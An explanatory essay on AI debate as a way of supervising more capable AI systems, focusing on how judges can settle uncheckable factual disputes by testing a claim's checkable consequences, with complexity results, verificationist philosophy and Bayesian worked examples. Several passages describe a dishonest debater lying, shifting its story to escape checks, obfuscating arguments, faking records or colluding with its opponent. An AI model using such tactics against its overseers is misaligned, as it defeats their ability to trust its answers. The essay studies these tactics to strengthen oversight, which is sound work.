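# Settling Unverifiable Factual Disputes in AI Debate Through Checkable Consequences

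## AI debate and the facts a judge cannot check

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI system) reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge should only have to follow the argument and settle whatever small point remains in dispute at the end, rather than work out the answer alone.

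Sometimes the judge cannot settle that point either. The debaters may disagree about what a laboratory measured last year, or about what a document said before somebody shredded it. The honest debater, the one defending the true answer, then has to find something else the judge can check. One option is an implication of the dishonest debater's claim. If that claim were true, for example, a sum would come out differently, or a record would contain an entry that it lacks.

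The contested claim is the factual statement on which the two debaters disagree. A check is an observation, calculation or look-up whose result the debaters cannot fake. The judge's reach is the set of checks the judge can carry out with the time, money and access available. A claim is unverifiable if no single check within that reach settles it directly, so a claim that is unverifiable for one judge may be routine to check for another who has access to the relevant archive.

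### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game while working at OpenAI. Its simplest form goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer (the two answers may coincide).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads everything and decides who wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum, and each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

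In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns and Bob wins. The debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It does not stop just because the judge feels sure, since the judge may never have thought of the passport. The debaters follow one line of objections and replies instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and a debater who abandons the line (by suddenly proposing Hawaii, say) loses. The judge can put some trust in a single line because a strong opponent would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one.

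Debate then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another. If it holds, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that systems trained by playing against copies of themselves will find that strategy.

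### Too little computation, or too little information

Judges fail for different reasons. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list "limited cognitive capacity" separately from "lack of domain knowledge". Choosing a chess move or designing a city's transit system can take more computation than a person can manage, even one who has all the relevant facts. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice may depend on medical and legal facts the person answering never learned.

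When a judge lacks the computation to check a claim, debate works well because it can narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million (the true number is 78,498). The judge has no time to count them but can add, so Alice must say how many lie below 500,000, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about twenty rounds, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Alice would have done better to give the correct total, because Bob would then have had no winning reply.

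Each round of this procedure replaces a dispute with a smaller one. In this example, the judge can work out the last one from the digits of a number, without learning anything new about the world. In a dispute over hospital records, Alice might say that 412 of 1,000 patients recovered, and Bob might say fewer. About ten rounds of halving would narrow the dispute to whether one patient recovered. If the judge can open her file, one look-up replaces days of reading. If the hospital refuses access, the judge is no better able to answer this smaller question than the original.

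The value of debate theory depends partly on how often the judge lacks information rather than computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) complain that work on scalable oversight (the supervision of AI systems too capable for people to check directly) mostly assumes that the AI's advantage is computational. They think the advantage more likely consists of facts about the universe that the system has learned and people have not, because the hardest computational problems should stay hard for any physical machine. If AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to solve an intractable problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that nature produces. This general argument does not establish which gap matters more in any particular task, but it suggests that missing information is the usual case.

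Experimenters have often given debaters information that the judge lacks. Few AI systems could out-think a person in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested letting the debaters read a source hidden from the judge, which gives them an advantage in knowledge in place of one in reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a caution about this design, which is that very capable systems would probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. The type of advantage seems to affect the results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, when researchers extended the work to mathematics, coding and logic. The hidden-source experiments are closer to disputes over unverifiable facts, although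 their rules usually let the judge see pieces of the source.

### The PSPACE theorem and its last step

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, generalizes the prime-counting trick. Here the judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Without debaters, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If Alice can propose evidence x for H to inspect, H can answer the questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies them. If an opponent can then reply with y, Alice wins a question q when there is some x for which H outputs 1 whatever y is, or in symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula.

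When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems debate can settle are those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. Their proof uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of alternating "there exists" and "for all". One debater chooses values for the "there exists" variables, and the other chooses values for the "for all" variables.

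Most of the later criticism of the theorem concerns its assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the main obstacle for realistic debaters, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find with reasonable effort.

For unverifiable facts, the more important assumption is that H can evaluate the last disputed statement using only the question, any material that comes with it, and what the debaters have said. H can work out whether a number is prime from the number itself, but nothing in the transcript determines whether a patient recovered. Irving and colleagues present the complexity results as "analogies only" and ask at some length whether people can judge the final step even in mathematics, where it may involve words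 they don't know. Errors in judging can also multiply a learner's mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which a learner needs only d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, while k corrupted verdicts force on the order of d times k mistakes. These are worst cases, but in ordinary online learning the number of extra mistakes caused by k wrong labels grows only about as fast as k.

Newer protocols still assume that a human can judge the last step. In one example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the real share is no more than half, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from those she cited in support, so his chance of finding a misdescribed paper is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. Repeating the debate enough times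 will almost certainly catch her. But a human still has to judge whether the chosen paper is correct, and if it rests on unpublished measurements, the protocol cannot produce them.

Theorists can model outside information as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each query. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to represent human judgement, search results, camera or sensor readings, and the outputs of other software. The main theorems about a single system convincing a sceptical verifier fail once an oracle is included. Two competing debaters make efficient checking possible again and, under suitable assumptions, a constant number of queries is enough for any polynomial-time computation. In one of the paper's examples, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice excludes a study as flawed, Bob objects,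 and the judge asks human raters about that one exclusion instead of redoing the review. The model assumes that the judge may query the oracle, but it does not explain what gives the judge that right when someone else holds the information.

### How few checks a judge may need

Given access, the number of checks can be very small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f on n input bits, written DQC(f). It is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the input and the debate transcript together, under some protocol in which the honest debater can always force the correct verdict. Their main theorem is

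PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length advice string that may depend on the input's length but not on its content. It is exactly the class of functions that a judge can decide by reading a logarithmic number of bits, so the judge needs to read very little to decide nearly everything that debate can decide efficiently.

Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit that computes the verdict, and Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the three values at that gate, then checks whether the output follows from the inputs. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is about 43 bits for a trillion gates. The paper's headline figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input is log₂ of a million with the constant factor left out. It is also the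 minimum if every input bit can matter to the answer, because any protocol then needs at least log₂ n queries for an n-bit input.

The judge reads only a few bits but must be able to read any of them, because the debaters determine where they disagree. The lower-bound proof for judges who choose their queries at random shows why. It pairs two inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite correct answers, and builds a single transcript that is a legitimate debate for both. A judge who does not read the differing bit returns the same verdict on both inputs and gets one of them wrong.

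### The hidden coin

The smallest case is a coin flip that both debaters see but the judge does not. One debater says heads and the other says tails. The input is one bit and nothing needs computing, but the judge can only guess, because each debater can say exactly the same things however the coin landed.

Both founding papers briefly mention facts the judge cannot check. Irving and colleagues do so while discussing sources too large to show to the judge, such as a ten-gigapixel image. They say that debaters may reveal small parts of the source, but that debate works only if the revealed part "cannot be a lie". They add that it is "impossible to usefully debate whether a coin flip is heads or tails" if nobody ever reveals the coin. A year later, Irving and Askell wrote more generally that it is "impossible to usefully debate a question where the judge has nothing to check", with the coin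 as their example.

These statements are not quite equivalent, and the second is better. A judge who never sees the coin may still have something to check. If two colleagues flipped it to decide who would pay for lunch, and the loser paid by card, a bank statement is evidence of how it landed. If the flip left no trace, the judge could only guess, so a sensible judge would decline to choose. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes rules under which a judge who has not seen fully satisfactory evidence can stay at 50-50 even when one side has argued much better.

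### Where checks come from

Debate proposals and experiments draw on a handful of sources, and each has its own reason why a debater cannot simply make up the result:

- A revealed part of the source. The debater picks a region of an image or a passage of a web page, and the system running the debate displays it. In the most extreme version the judge sees a single pixel.
- A verified quotation. The judge sees excerpts from a text that only the debaters have read in full. Matching an excerpt against the text establishes that the words occur there. It leaves open whether they mean what the debater says they mean.
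- Code the judge can run. Bowman includes this among the kinds of evidence debaters should supply for factual claims, along with links to scientific papers. The judge sees the output first-hand.
- A public record. Irving and Askell suggest letting debaters in physics quote a sentence or paragraph from Wikipedia, perhaps with limits on which pages. The protection is that somebody other than the debaters wrote the record.
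- The judge's own knowledge. Some facts a judge recognises as true on hearing them, and some inferences a judge can follow without knowing the subject.

A judge can sometimes check private records too. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers checks that depend on a physician's judgement or a laboratory test. In its scheme, the physician or laboratory digitally signs each question and answer. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the answer is genuine without asking again, so a debater could relay a test result to a judge who has no access to the laboratory. The judge no longer has to trust the debater, but must trust the laboratory to sign only real results and keep its key safe.

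The judge's own knowledge is the easiest source to use and probably the least dependable. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems right. A dishonest debater who opens with a popular falsehood starts with an advantage. They also give a more encouraging example, in which two debaters argue over a proof in category theory, a very abstract part of mathematics. The debaters agree on three statements about "functors" and "adjoints" but dispute a fourth that follows from them. A judge with basic mathematics can see that the fourth follows, and can rule against the debater who denies it, without knowing what a functor is.

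## What makes something a checkable consequence

A check helps the judge only once a debater connects it to the contested claim. Suppose Alice says that a planning committee met at its offices on 3 March, Bob says that it did not, and no minutes survive. The judge can still read the log from the building's card reader. If the committee met that day, and nobody can enter without swiping their own card, then the log for that day should list the members' cards.

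This argument has a contested claim C (the committee met), an auxiliary assumption A (nobody enters without swiping a card) and a statement E that the judge can check (the log lists the members' cards). As a first attempt at a definition, we might call E a checkable consequence of C when C and A together entail E, meaning that E must be true if both of them are, and the judge can check E. The argument needs A because, without it, the committee could have met without its members swiping their cards.

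### The assumption that connects anything to anything

This definition is too weak because it puts no limit on A. If debaters may assume whatever they like, every claim has every statement as a consequence. Suppose Alice claims that the committee met on 3 March, and everyone can see that the office clock runs four minutes fast. She can assume "if the committee met on 3 March, the office clock runs four minutes fast". Together with her claim, this entails that the clock runs four minutes fast, so when the judge looks at the clock, Alice can say her claim has passed a test. Bob can instead assume "if the committee met on 3 March, the office clock keeps perfect time" and say that the same check refutes her claim.

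The British philosopher A. J. Ayer ran into this problem in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), where he wanted a test that would separate statements of fact from metaphysical nonsense. His example of nonsense, from a book by F. H. Bradley, was "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". He could not demand conclusive proof from observation, since no finite series of observations proves a general law such as "arsenic is poisonous". He settled for a weaker test, which counts a statement as factual if we can deduce some possible observation from it together with other premises, but not from those premises alone.

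Ayer required only that an observation be possible in principle. Nobody in 1936 could see the far side of the Moon, but Ayer knew what he would look for there, so he counted a claim about its mountains as factual. A debate judge needs an observation that is possible now. Apart from this difference, Ayer's criterion has the same form as the first attempt above, with one extra clause about the other premises.

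The extra clause does not stop the trick with the clock. "If C then E" does not entail E by itself, so it can serve as one of the other premises, and adding C then yields E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* sets out this objection, and *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes, credits it to Isaiah Berlin. Berlin published his criticisms of Ayer's argument in "Verification" (1938–9). In his summary of that paper in *Aristotelian Society Synopses I* (1954), he says its main contention is that the criterion cannot, even in principle, be applied to all empirical belief and knowledge.

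### Ayer's repair and Church's reply

Ayer accepted the objection and rewrote the criterion for the second edition in 1946. The new version has two levels:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if, together with some observation statements, it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of the other premises must be analytic (true because of what its words mean), directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

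Three years later the logician Alonzo Church (1949) refuted this version in a two-page review of the book. Take any statement S, however nonsensical, and three observation statements O₁, O₂ and O₃, none of which entails another. Then build the compound statement

M = (¬O₁ ∧ O₂) ∨ (O₃ ∧ ¬S).

In words, either O₁ is false and O₂ is true, or O₃ is true and S is false. The argument then runs as follows:

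1. Add O₁ to M. This rules out the left half of M, so the right half must hold, and O₃ follows. O₁ alone does not entail O₃, so M is directly verifiable.
2. Add S to M instead. This rules out the right half, so the left half must hold, and O₂ follows.
3. If M alone does not entail O₂, then S is indirectly verifiable, because it yields O₂ with the help of a premise that Ayer allows.
4. If M alone does entail O₂, then each half of M must entail it, including the right half. So ¬S together with O₃ entails O₂. Since O₃ alone does not, ¬S is directly verifiable.

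Whatever S is, either S or its denial passes the test. If S is nonsense, so is its denial, which means that a nonsensical sentence passes. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science sympathetic to Ayer's aims, reviewed this history in an essay that Ayer (1959) reprinted in *Logical Positivism*. He concluded that it was useless to keep looking for a criterion that tests sentences one at a time by what observations can be deduced from them.

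A debate judge can escape the difficulty more easily than Ayer could. Ayer's rules require only that the other premises be testable, and a testable premise may be false. "If the committee met on 3 March, the office clock runs four minutes fast" is testable, since someone could have watched the committee room and looked at the clock, but nobody has any reason to believe it. Ayer could not appeal to what people have reason to believe, because he wanted a test of meaning that would hold for everyone. A debate has a particular judge, so the debaters can ask what that judge accepts.

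Suppose Alice offers the judge Church's statement M, with her own claim C in place of S. The judge might accept M because O₁ is false and O₂ is true, but then the judge already accepts O₂, and C adds nothing. The judge might instead accept M because O₃ is true and C is false, but then Alice has lost the debate. Or a reliable witness might have vouched for M as a whole without saying which half is true. M would then provide real information connecting C to O₂, and Alice would be entitled to use it.

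So A must be something the judge accepts independently of C. Otherwise, doubt about C can make the judge confident in a worthless assumption. Logicians usually read "if C then E" as "either C is false or E is true". Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the committee met and, not having seen the clock, a 50% chance that it is fast. Alice's assumption that if the committee met, the clock is fast is false only if the committee met and the clock is not fast, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The judge should therefore be 95% confident in the assumption, almost entirely because the meeting probably never happened. If the judge supposes that the meeting did happen, their confidence in the assumption falls to 50%.

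This suggests testing whether the judge would accept A both when supposing that C is true and when supposing that it is false. The rule about swiping cards passes if, for example, the building's manager can confirm it without knowing whether the committee met. The test also excludes any assumption that contradicts C. Such an assumption and C would together entail every statement, so a debater could derive any consequence they wanted.

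### What the claim has to add

The judge's assumptions must not entail E by themselves. If a guard swipes in every morning, then "the log for 3 March has at least one entry" follows whether or not the committee met, so the judge learns nothing about the meeting from finding an entry. Ayer included this condition in both versions of his criterion. The condition is not sufficient, but without it every routine fact would count in favor of some debater's claim.

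Logic has a name for a claim that fails this condition for every check the judge could make. A theory is a conservative extension of an older one if it keeps everything the older theory proves and proves nothing new that the older theory's vocabulary can express. The new theory may introduce new terms and prove a great deal about them. Here, let Γ (the Greek letter gamma) be the set of statements within the judge's reach, and let A be everything the judge accepts independently of C. Then adding C is conservative for Γ when

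for every E in Γ, if A and C together entail E, then A alone entails E.

If the hidden coin flip left no trace, adding "it landed heads" is conservative, because it gives the judge nothing new to check. It stops being conservative if the judge can read the bank statement and accepts that the loser of the flip paid for lunch by card. The judge can then check the claim against the statement, although "heads" means the same in both cases.

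Claims about what an untried check would have shown do not belong in Γ. If a debater says "anyone who phoned the office on 3 March would have heard that the committee was in session" and nobody phoned, the judge has nothing to check. Hempel describes a related problem in defining temperature. Suppose "this object is at 20 degrees" means "if a thermometer is touching this object, the thermometer reads 20". On the logician's reading of "if", every object that no thermometer is touching then counts as being at 20 degrees, and, by the matching definition, at 90 degrees too.

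Being non-conservative is still a demanding standard, because it concerns only what C and A entail with certainty. If most people swipe their cards but some follow a colleague through the open door, the meeting entails nothing about the log. But it makes the members' entries more likely, so a sensible judge would want to check for them.

### Telling the two sides apart

Hempel noticed that a claim with no testable consequences can be attached to one that has them. "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect" entails everything that "all swans are white" entails, so if the claim about swans passes a test based on consequences, the whole sentence passes too. Debaters can exploit this with ordinary factual claims. Suppose Alice claims that the committee met on 3 March and approved a contract. The members' entries in the door log follow from her claim and the rule about cards. But if Bob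 claims that the committee met that day and rejected the contract, the same entries follow from his claim too. The log is then irrelevant to their dispute, even though it contains the entries Alice predicted.

The last requirement is therefore that E should be more likely if one side is right than if the other is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayer came to think that a fool-proof criterion of meaning would have to wait for a satisfactory account of confirmation, meaning an account of how evidence supports a claim. Debate can manage with a modest one, because the judge has only two stated answers to compare. Write R for the rival claim and P(E|C) for the probability of E on the supposition that C is true. The likelihood ratio is

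P(E|C) / P(E|R).

After observing E, the judge multiplies the prior odds on C against R by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger E is as evidence.

To see how this works, return to the original dispute, in which Bob says that no meeting took place. The judge is 80% confident that the door recorded everyone who came in, and thinks that an unreliable door would still have recorded these particular members half the time. That gives P(E|C) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Members also come to the building for other reasons, so the judge puts P(E|R) at 0.3, and the likelihood ratio is 3. If the judge starts out thinking that the two sides are equally likely to be right, and then finds the entries, the probability that the committee met is

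(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If the entries are missing, the relevant probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, and the result is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

Before opening the log, the judge thinks there is a 0.6 chance of finding the entries. Weighting the probability of C after each result by the chance of that result gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the judge's starting probability. This weighted average equals the starting probability for any check. So if finding E would raise the probability of C, not finding E must lower it, and a debater who says that either result would favour their side is mistaken or bluffing.

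The starting odds matter as well. A judge who initially gave the meeting a 10% chance would have odds of 1 to 9. Finding the entries would raise them to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%, so the judge would still have good reason to side with Bob even though the evidence favoured Alice.

The full definition then goes as follows. For a judge who accepts the assumptions A, a statement E is a checkable consequence of C if:

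- E is within the judge's reach;
- C and A together entail E, or make it very likely if A is itself only probable;
- the judge accepts A whether C is supposed true or supposed false;
- A does not do the same for E without C.

E is also a discriminating consequence if P(E|C) and P(E|R) differ. Either debater can propose one. Alice might propose a consequence of her claim that she expects the judge to find, and Bob might propose one that he expects to be missing.

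### Refuting a claim and supporting it

In the example, finding the entries multiplied the odds on Alice's claim by three, while not finding them would have divided the odds by seven. This gap comes partly from the particular numbers, but it also has a logical basis. If C and A together entail E, and E is false, then C and A cannot both be true, so a judge who accepts A has to reject C (modus tollens). But if E is true, C does not follow, even if the judge accepts A, because E may have another explanation. For instance, the members' cards may be in the log because they all came in for a colleague's leaving party.

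The following table shows the probability of C after each result, for a judge who starts at 50%.

| P(E given C) | P(E given R) | P(C) if the judge finds E | P(C) if E is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a claim C guarantees a consequence E, then finding that E is false refutes C, whatever the rival claim implies about E. Finding that E is true is strong evidence for C only if E would be surprising were the rival claim true. If E would probably have been true anyway, confirming it is almost no evidence. A debater who wants to support a claim should therefore look for consequences that the other side's account makes unlikely.

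The row with 0.05 and 0.0005 reverses the usual pattern. It might describe a dated photograph of the committee around its table. Few meetings leave such a photograph, so its absence means very little, but a genuine one would almost prove that the meeting took place. By the definition above, the photograph is evidence for the meeting but not a consequence of it, because the meeting did not make a photograph likely. Honest debaters should produce evidence like this when they have it, but they cannot count on having it. The consequences of a false claim can be examined whether or not anyone kept such evidence.

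Ayer denied that observation can ever refute a claim conclusively, because we always assume that conditions were as we took them to be, and it is always logically possible that they were not. In terms of the definition, a refutation of C is only as secure as A, which is why the door log's row has 0.125 in its last column instead of zero.

Support can accumulate over several checks. Rudolf Carnap, another leading logical positivist, argues in *Testability and Meaning* (1936) that his example sentence yields an infinite number of predictions, so no series of successes completely verifies it. Confirmation increases gradually, and in practice people often stop testing after a few successes because they are certain enough. If each success has a likelihood ratio of 3, five successes would take even odds to 243 to 1, but only if the checks are independent of one another whichever side is right.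 Five members' entries in a single log are not five independent checks, since one leaving party would explain them all.

The form of a claim also affects which side has the easier job. One unpaid invoice refutes "the office paid every invoice" and proves "the office left at least one invoice unpaid", whereas proving the first claim or refuting the second requires checking every invoice. "Every liquid has a boiling point" means that for every liquid there is a temperature at which it boils, and no finite set of observations can prove or refute that. Philosophers worried about such claims because they cover infinitely many cases. An archive is finite, but a judge who has time to open only ten of its files faces much the same problem.

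Refuting one debater does not always prove the other right. It does if Bob's answer is that Alice is wrong. But if Alice says that 412 patients recovered and Bob says 398, a consequence that rules out 412 leaves many other totals open. The judge can be right to rule against Alice and still have no good reason to believe Bob's figure.

### The dragon in the garage

Carl Sagan gave a well-known example of a claim with no checkable consequences in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). A man says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. When a visitor looks in and sees no dragon, the man says it is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the man says it floats. He adds that an infrared sensor would not detect its fire, because the fire is heatless, and that spray paint would not stick to it, because it has no body.

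The claim had a checkable consequence at the start. Anyone who accepts that dragons are large and visible can deduce that a dragon in the garage would be seen, and the visitor saw none. Each of the man's replies removes a consequence by changing what he means by "dragon". By the end, adding his claim to what the visitor accepts is conservative, since it yields no new statement about flour, sensors or paint. Each possible result of every proposed test is as likely with the dragon as without it, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and further testing would not change the odds.

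Ayer would have called the final version of the dragon claim meaningless, because its truth is "consistent with any assumption whatsoever" about future experience. Taken literally, this test would also rule out "This die lands on six half the time", which is consistent with any series of rolls. Yet rolls can be evidence against that claim. Ten rolls without a six have a probability of about 0.001 if it is true and about 0.16 if the die is fair, so they favour the fair die by about 165 to 1. The dragon claim is uncheckable because every result is equally likely whether or not the dragon exists.

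A judge doesn't have to decide that a claim with no checkable consequences is meaningless. Berlin argued that whether we can verify a statement ultimately depends on whether we understand it, not the other way round. Anyone can understand the claim that an untraceable coin landed heads, even though it has no checkable consequences. For such a claim, the judge should keep whatever odds seemed right before the debate, which are very low for an invisible, floating, bodiless dragon.

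## Why a false claim should be easier to catch

A true claim, combined with true assumptions, entails only true statements. If the committee met on 3 March, and nobody enters the building without swiping a card, then everything that follows from these two facts is true, and Alice can invite the judge to check any of it. Some consequences of a false claim may also be true (the members' cards could be in the log because of a leaving party), but others may be false, and the judge can refute the claim by finding just one of those.

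This is the main reason to expect honest debaters to have an advantage. To get from there to a conclusion about who wins, we need five premises:

1. The false claim has a discriminating consequence within the judge's reach, and the check will go against it.
2. The honest debater can find that consequence.
3. The judge accepts the inference from the claim to the consequence.
4. The dishonest debater cannot change the claim to escape the consequence.
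5. Nobody can fake the result of the check.

Suppose all five hold, and Alice falsely says the committee met. Bob realises that if it had, the members' cards should be in the door log, and he knows they aren't. He explains this to the judge, who agrees that the entries should be there if Alice is right. Alice can no longer change her story to say the committee met in a café, and she can't edit the log. The judge opens it, finds no entries and rules against her. If she could foresee this, she would have done better to give the true answer.

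If any one of the premises fails, Alice might get away with her false claim. If the building has no card reader, and a meeting would have left no other trace, Bob has nothing to point to. If there is a card reader but Bob has never heard of it, nobody will check the log. If the judge thinks members often follow each other through the door, the missing entries will be weak evidence. If Alice can wait until Bob mentions the log and then say the committee met in a café, the log no longer bears on her claim. And if she can edit the log, she will add the missing entries.

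These premises describe the cleanest case, and weaker evidence helps the honest debater only on average. If Bob is right and the judge's earlier estimates about the door log are accurate, opening the log has a 30% chance of raising the judge's probability for Alice's false claim from 0.5 to 0.75 and a 70% chance of lowering it to 0.125. The average is about 0.31, so although the check may backfire, Bob should welcome it if he doesn't know the result.

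However, debaters usually know the result, and each will propose checks that favour their own side. The honest debater then needs better checks to choose from. Irving and colleagues think this is likely, at least for images. Discussing an experiment with handwritten digits, they offer the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. This seems plausible to the extent that a lie has to rely on details that happen to fit it.

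The honest debater doesn't have to catch every lie. Suppose that Bob, the honest debater, catches a false claim with probability p, that the judge otherwise guesses at random, and that nobody ever "catches" an honest debater by mistake. Bob then wins with probability p + (1 − p)/2. Even if p is only 0.2, he wins 60% of the time, which is enough to make honesty the better strategy for a debater who only wants to win. People relying on the verdict would want a higher rate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles that they ran at OpenAI in 2019. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Under the assumptions above, that would require p to be above 0.8.

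### The cat's eye and the blade of grass

Irving and colleagues built a website where three people could play a small version of debate. The two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say whatever they like and draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees these rectangles on a blank background. Each debater can also reveal one pixel per game, and the website shows its true colour. No single pixel shows whether the animal is a cat, so the judge cannot verify the contested claim.

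In the paper's example, Alice correctly says that the photograph shows a cat, while Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't deny that the centre is green, because Alice could reveal it, and admitting that it is an eye would undermine his claim. So he agrees that it is green but says it is a blade of grass, because the dog is playing in grass.

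This is a good lie because it makes that pixel useless to Alice. Both debaters now expect it to be green, so revealing it would have a likelihood ratio of 1. But a blade of grass is longer than an eye. Alice points to a thin rectangle and says that, if Bob were right, its top or bottom would be green. She can reveal only one pixel and her prediction covers two places, so it helps her if Bob has to say which end is green. If he says the top, she can reveal the top. If he says neither, he has to explain how the blade can be so short. The paper leaves out the remaining moves, but says the debate continues until the two disagree about one pixel and Bob cannot invent a plausible reply, at which point Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

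Bob could have defended his claim better by saying that the dog's fur hides both ends of the blade of grass. Fur would then appear above and below the green spot, as it would around a cat's eye, so Alice couldn't refute him by pointing to a pixel there. But if the cat is facing the camera, she can point to a second green spot of the same size, level with the first. Bob then needs a second blade of grass, again with both ends hidden. This doesn't refute his story outright, but the story now depends on an unlikely coincidence. If the judge thinks that one dog photograph in ten would contain one such spot, and that one in ten of those would contain a matching second spot, the two spots favour a cat by up to 100 to 1.

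### The ear behind the bricks

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives another example, using a photograph of a puppy with long, floppy ears. Red, the honest debater, says the animal is a dog and draws a rectangle around one of the ears. Blue says it is a cat and outlines a part of the same ear that looks like a cat's pointed ear.

Red concedes that the outline looks like an ear, since there is no point in disputing the shape. Red instead argues that if this were a whole cat's ear, part of a head would be next to it. Red marks where the head should be and says that the spot contains brick.

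Blue could claim that there is no brick there, but a single pixel might show that this is false. Blue says instead that the ear is pointing out from behind some bricks. This explains the missing head, but it also means there must be an edge where the bricks stop and the animal begins. Red marks a rectangle where that edge would have to be and says that it is all the same colour. The rectangle contains only more of the puppy's ear, and Blue resigns.

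Blue needed only an outline for the first lie, but defending it required a claim about how the cat and the wall were arranged, which had a consequence of its own. Red's last statement was also risky, because a single brick-coloured pixel inside the rectangle would have refuted it. Blue could see the whole photograph and could still reveal a pixel to the judge, but the rectangle contained no brick-coloured pixel to reveal.

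According to the paper, an honest player can use this approach to force disagreements onto smaller and smaller regions, until one pixel is enough to settle them. The prime-counting debate also narrows the dispute, by halving the range each round, but halving is a fixed procedure that always ends at a single number. Red had no such procedure and had to think of looking for an edge.

### The pixel nobody reveals

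Red won without revealing a pixel. Irving and colleagues argue that limiting each debater to one pixel hardly matters, because Alice can just tell the judge what colour a pixel is. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, they say, "not spending it is an admission that Alice is telling the truth." Alice can describe a thousand pixels, and Bob's single pixel protects the judge against a lie about any of them. The remaining limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

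How much the judge should read into Bob's silence depends on how likely he would be to expose a lie. Suppose the judge thinks that a statement of Alice's is as likely to be true as false. Bob would expose it with probability q if it were false, and would never challenge it if it were true. If he says nothing, the probability that the statement is true is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q).

For q = 0.9 this is about 0.91, and for q = 0.99 it is about 0.99. For q = 0.1 it is about 0.53, so Bob's silence is almost no evidence.

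In the pixel game, q should be close to 1. Bob can see every pixel, revealing one uses up nothing he needs later, and catching Alice in a lie wins him the game. Changing any of these details weakens the inference from his silence. If Alice calls a light grey pixel medium grey, the judge may not see a lie, so Bob has little reason to object. If checking a doubtful statement takes Bob a week, he may let it pass. And if he is colluding with Alice, his silence is no evidence that her claims are true.

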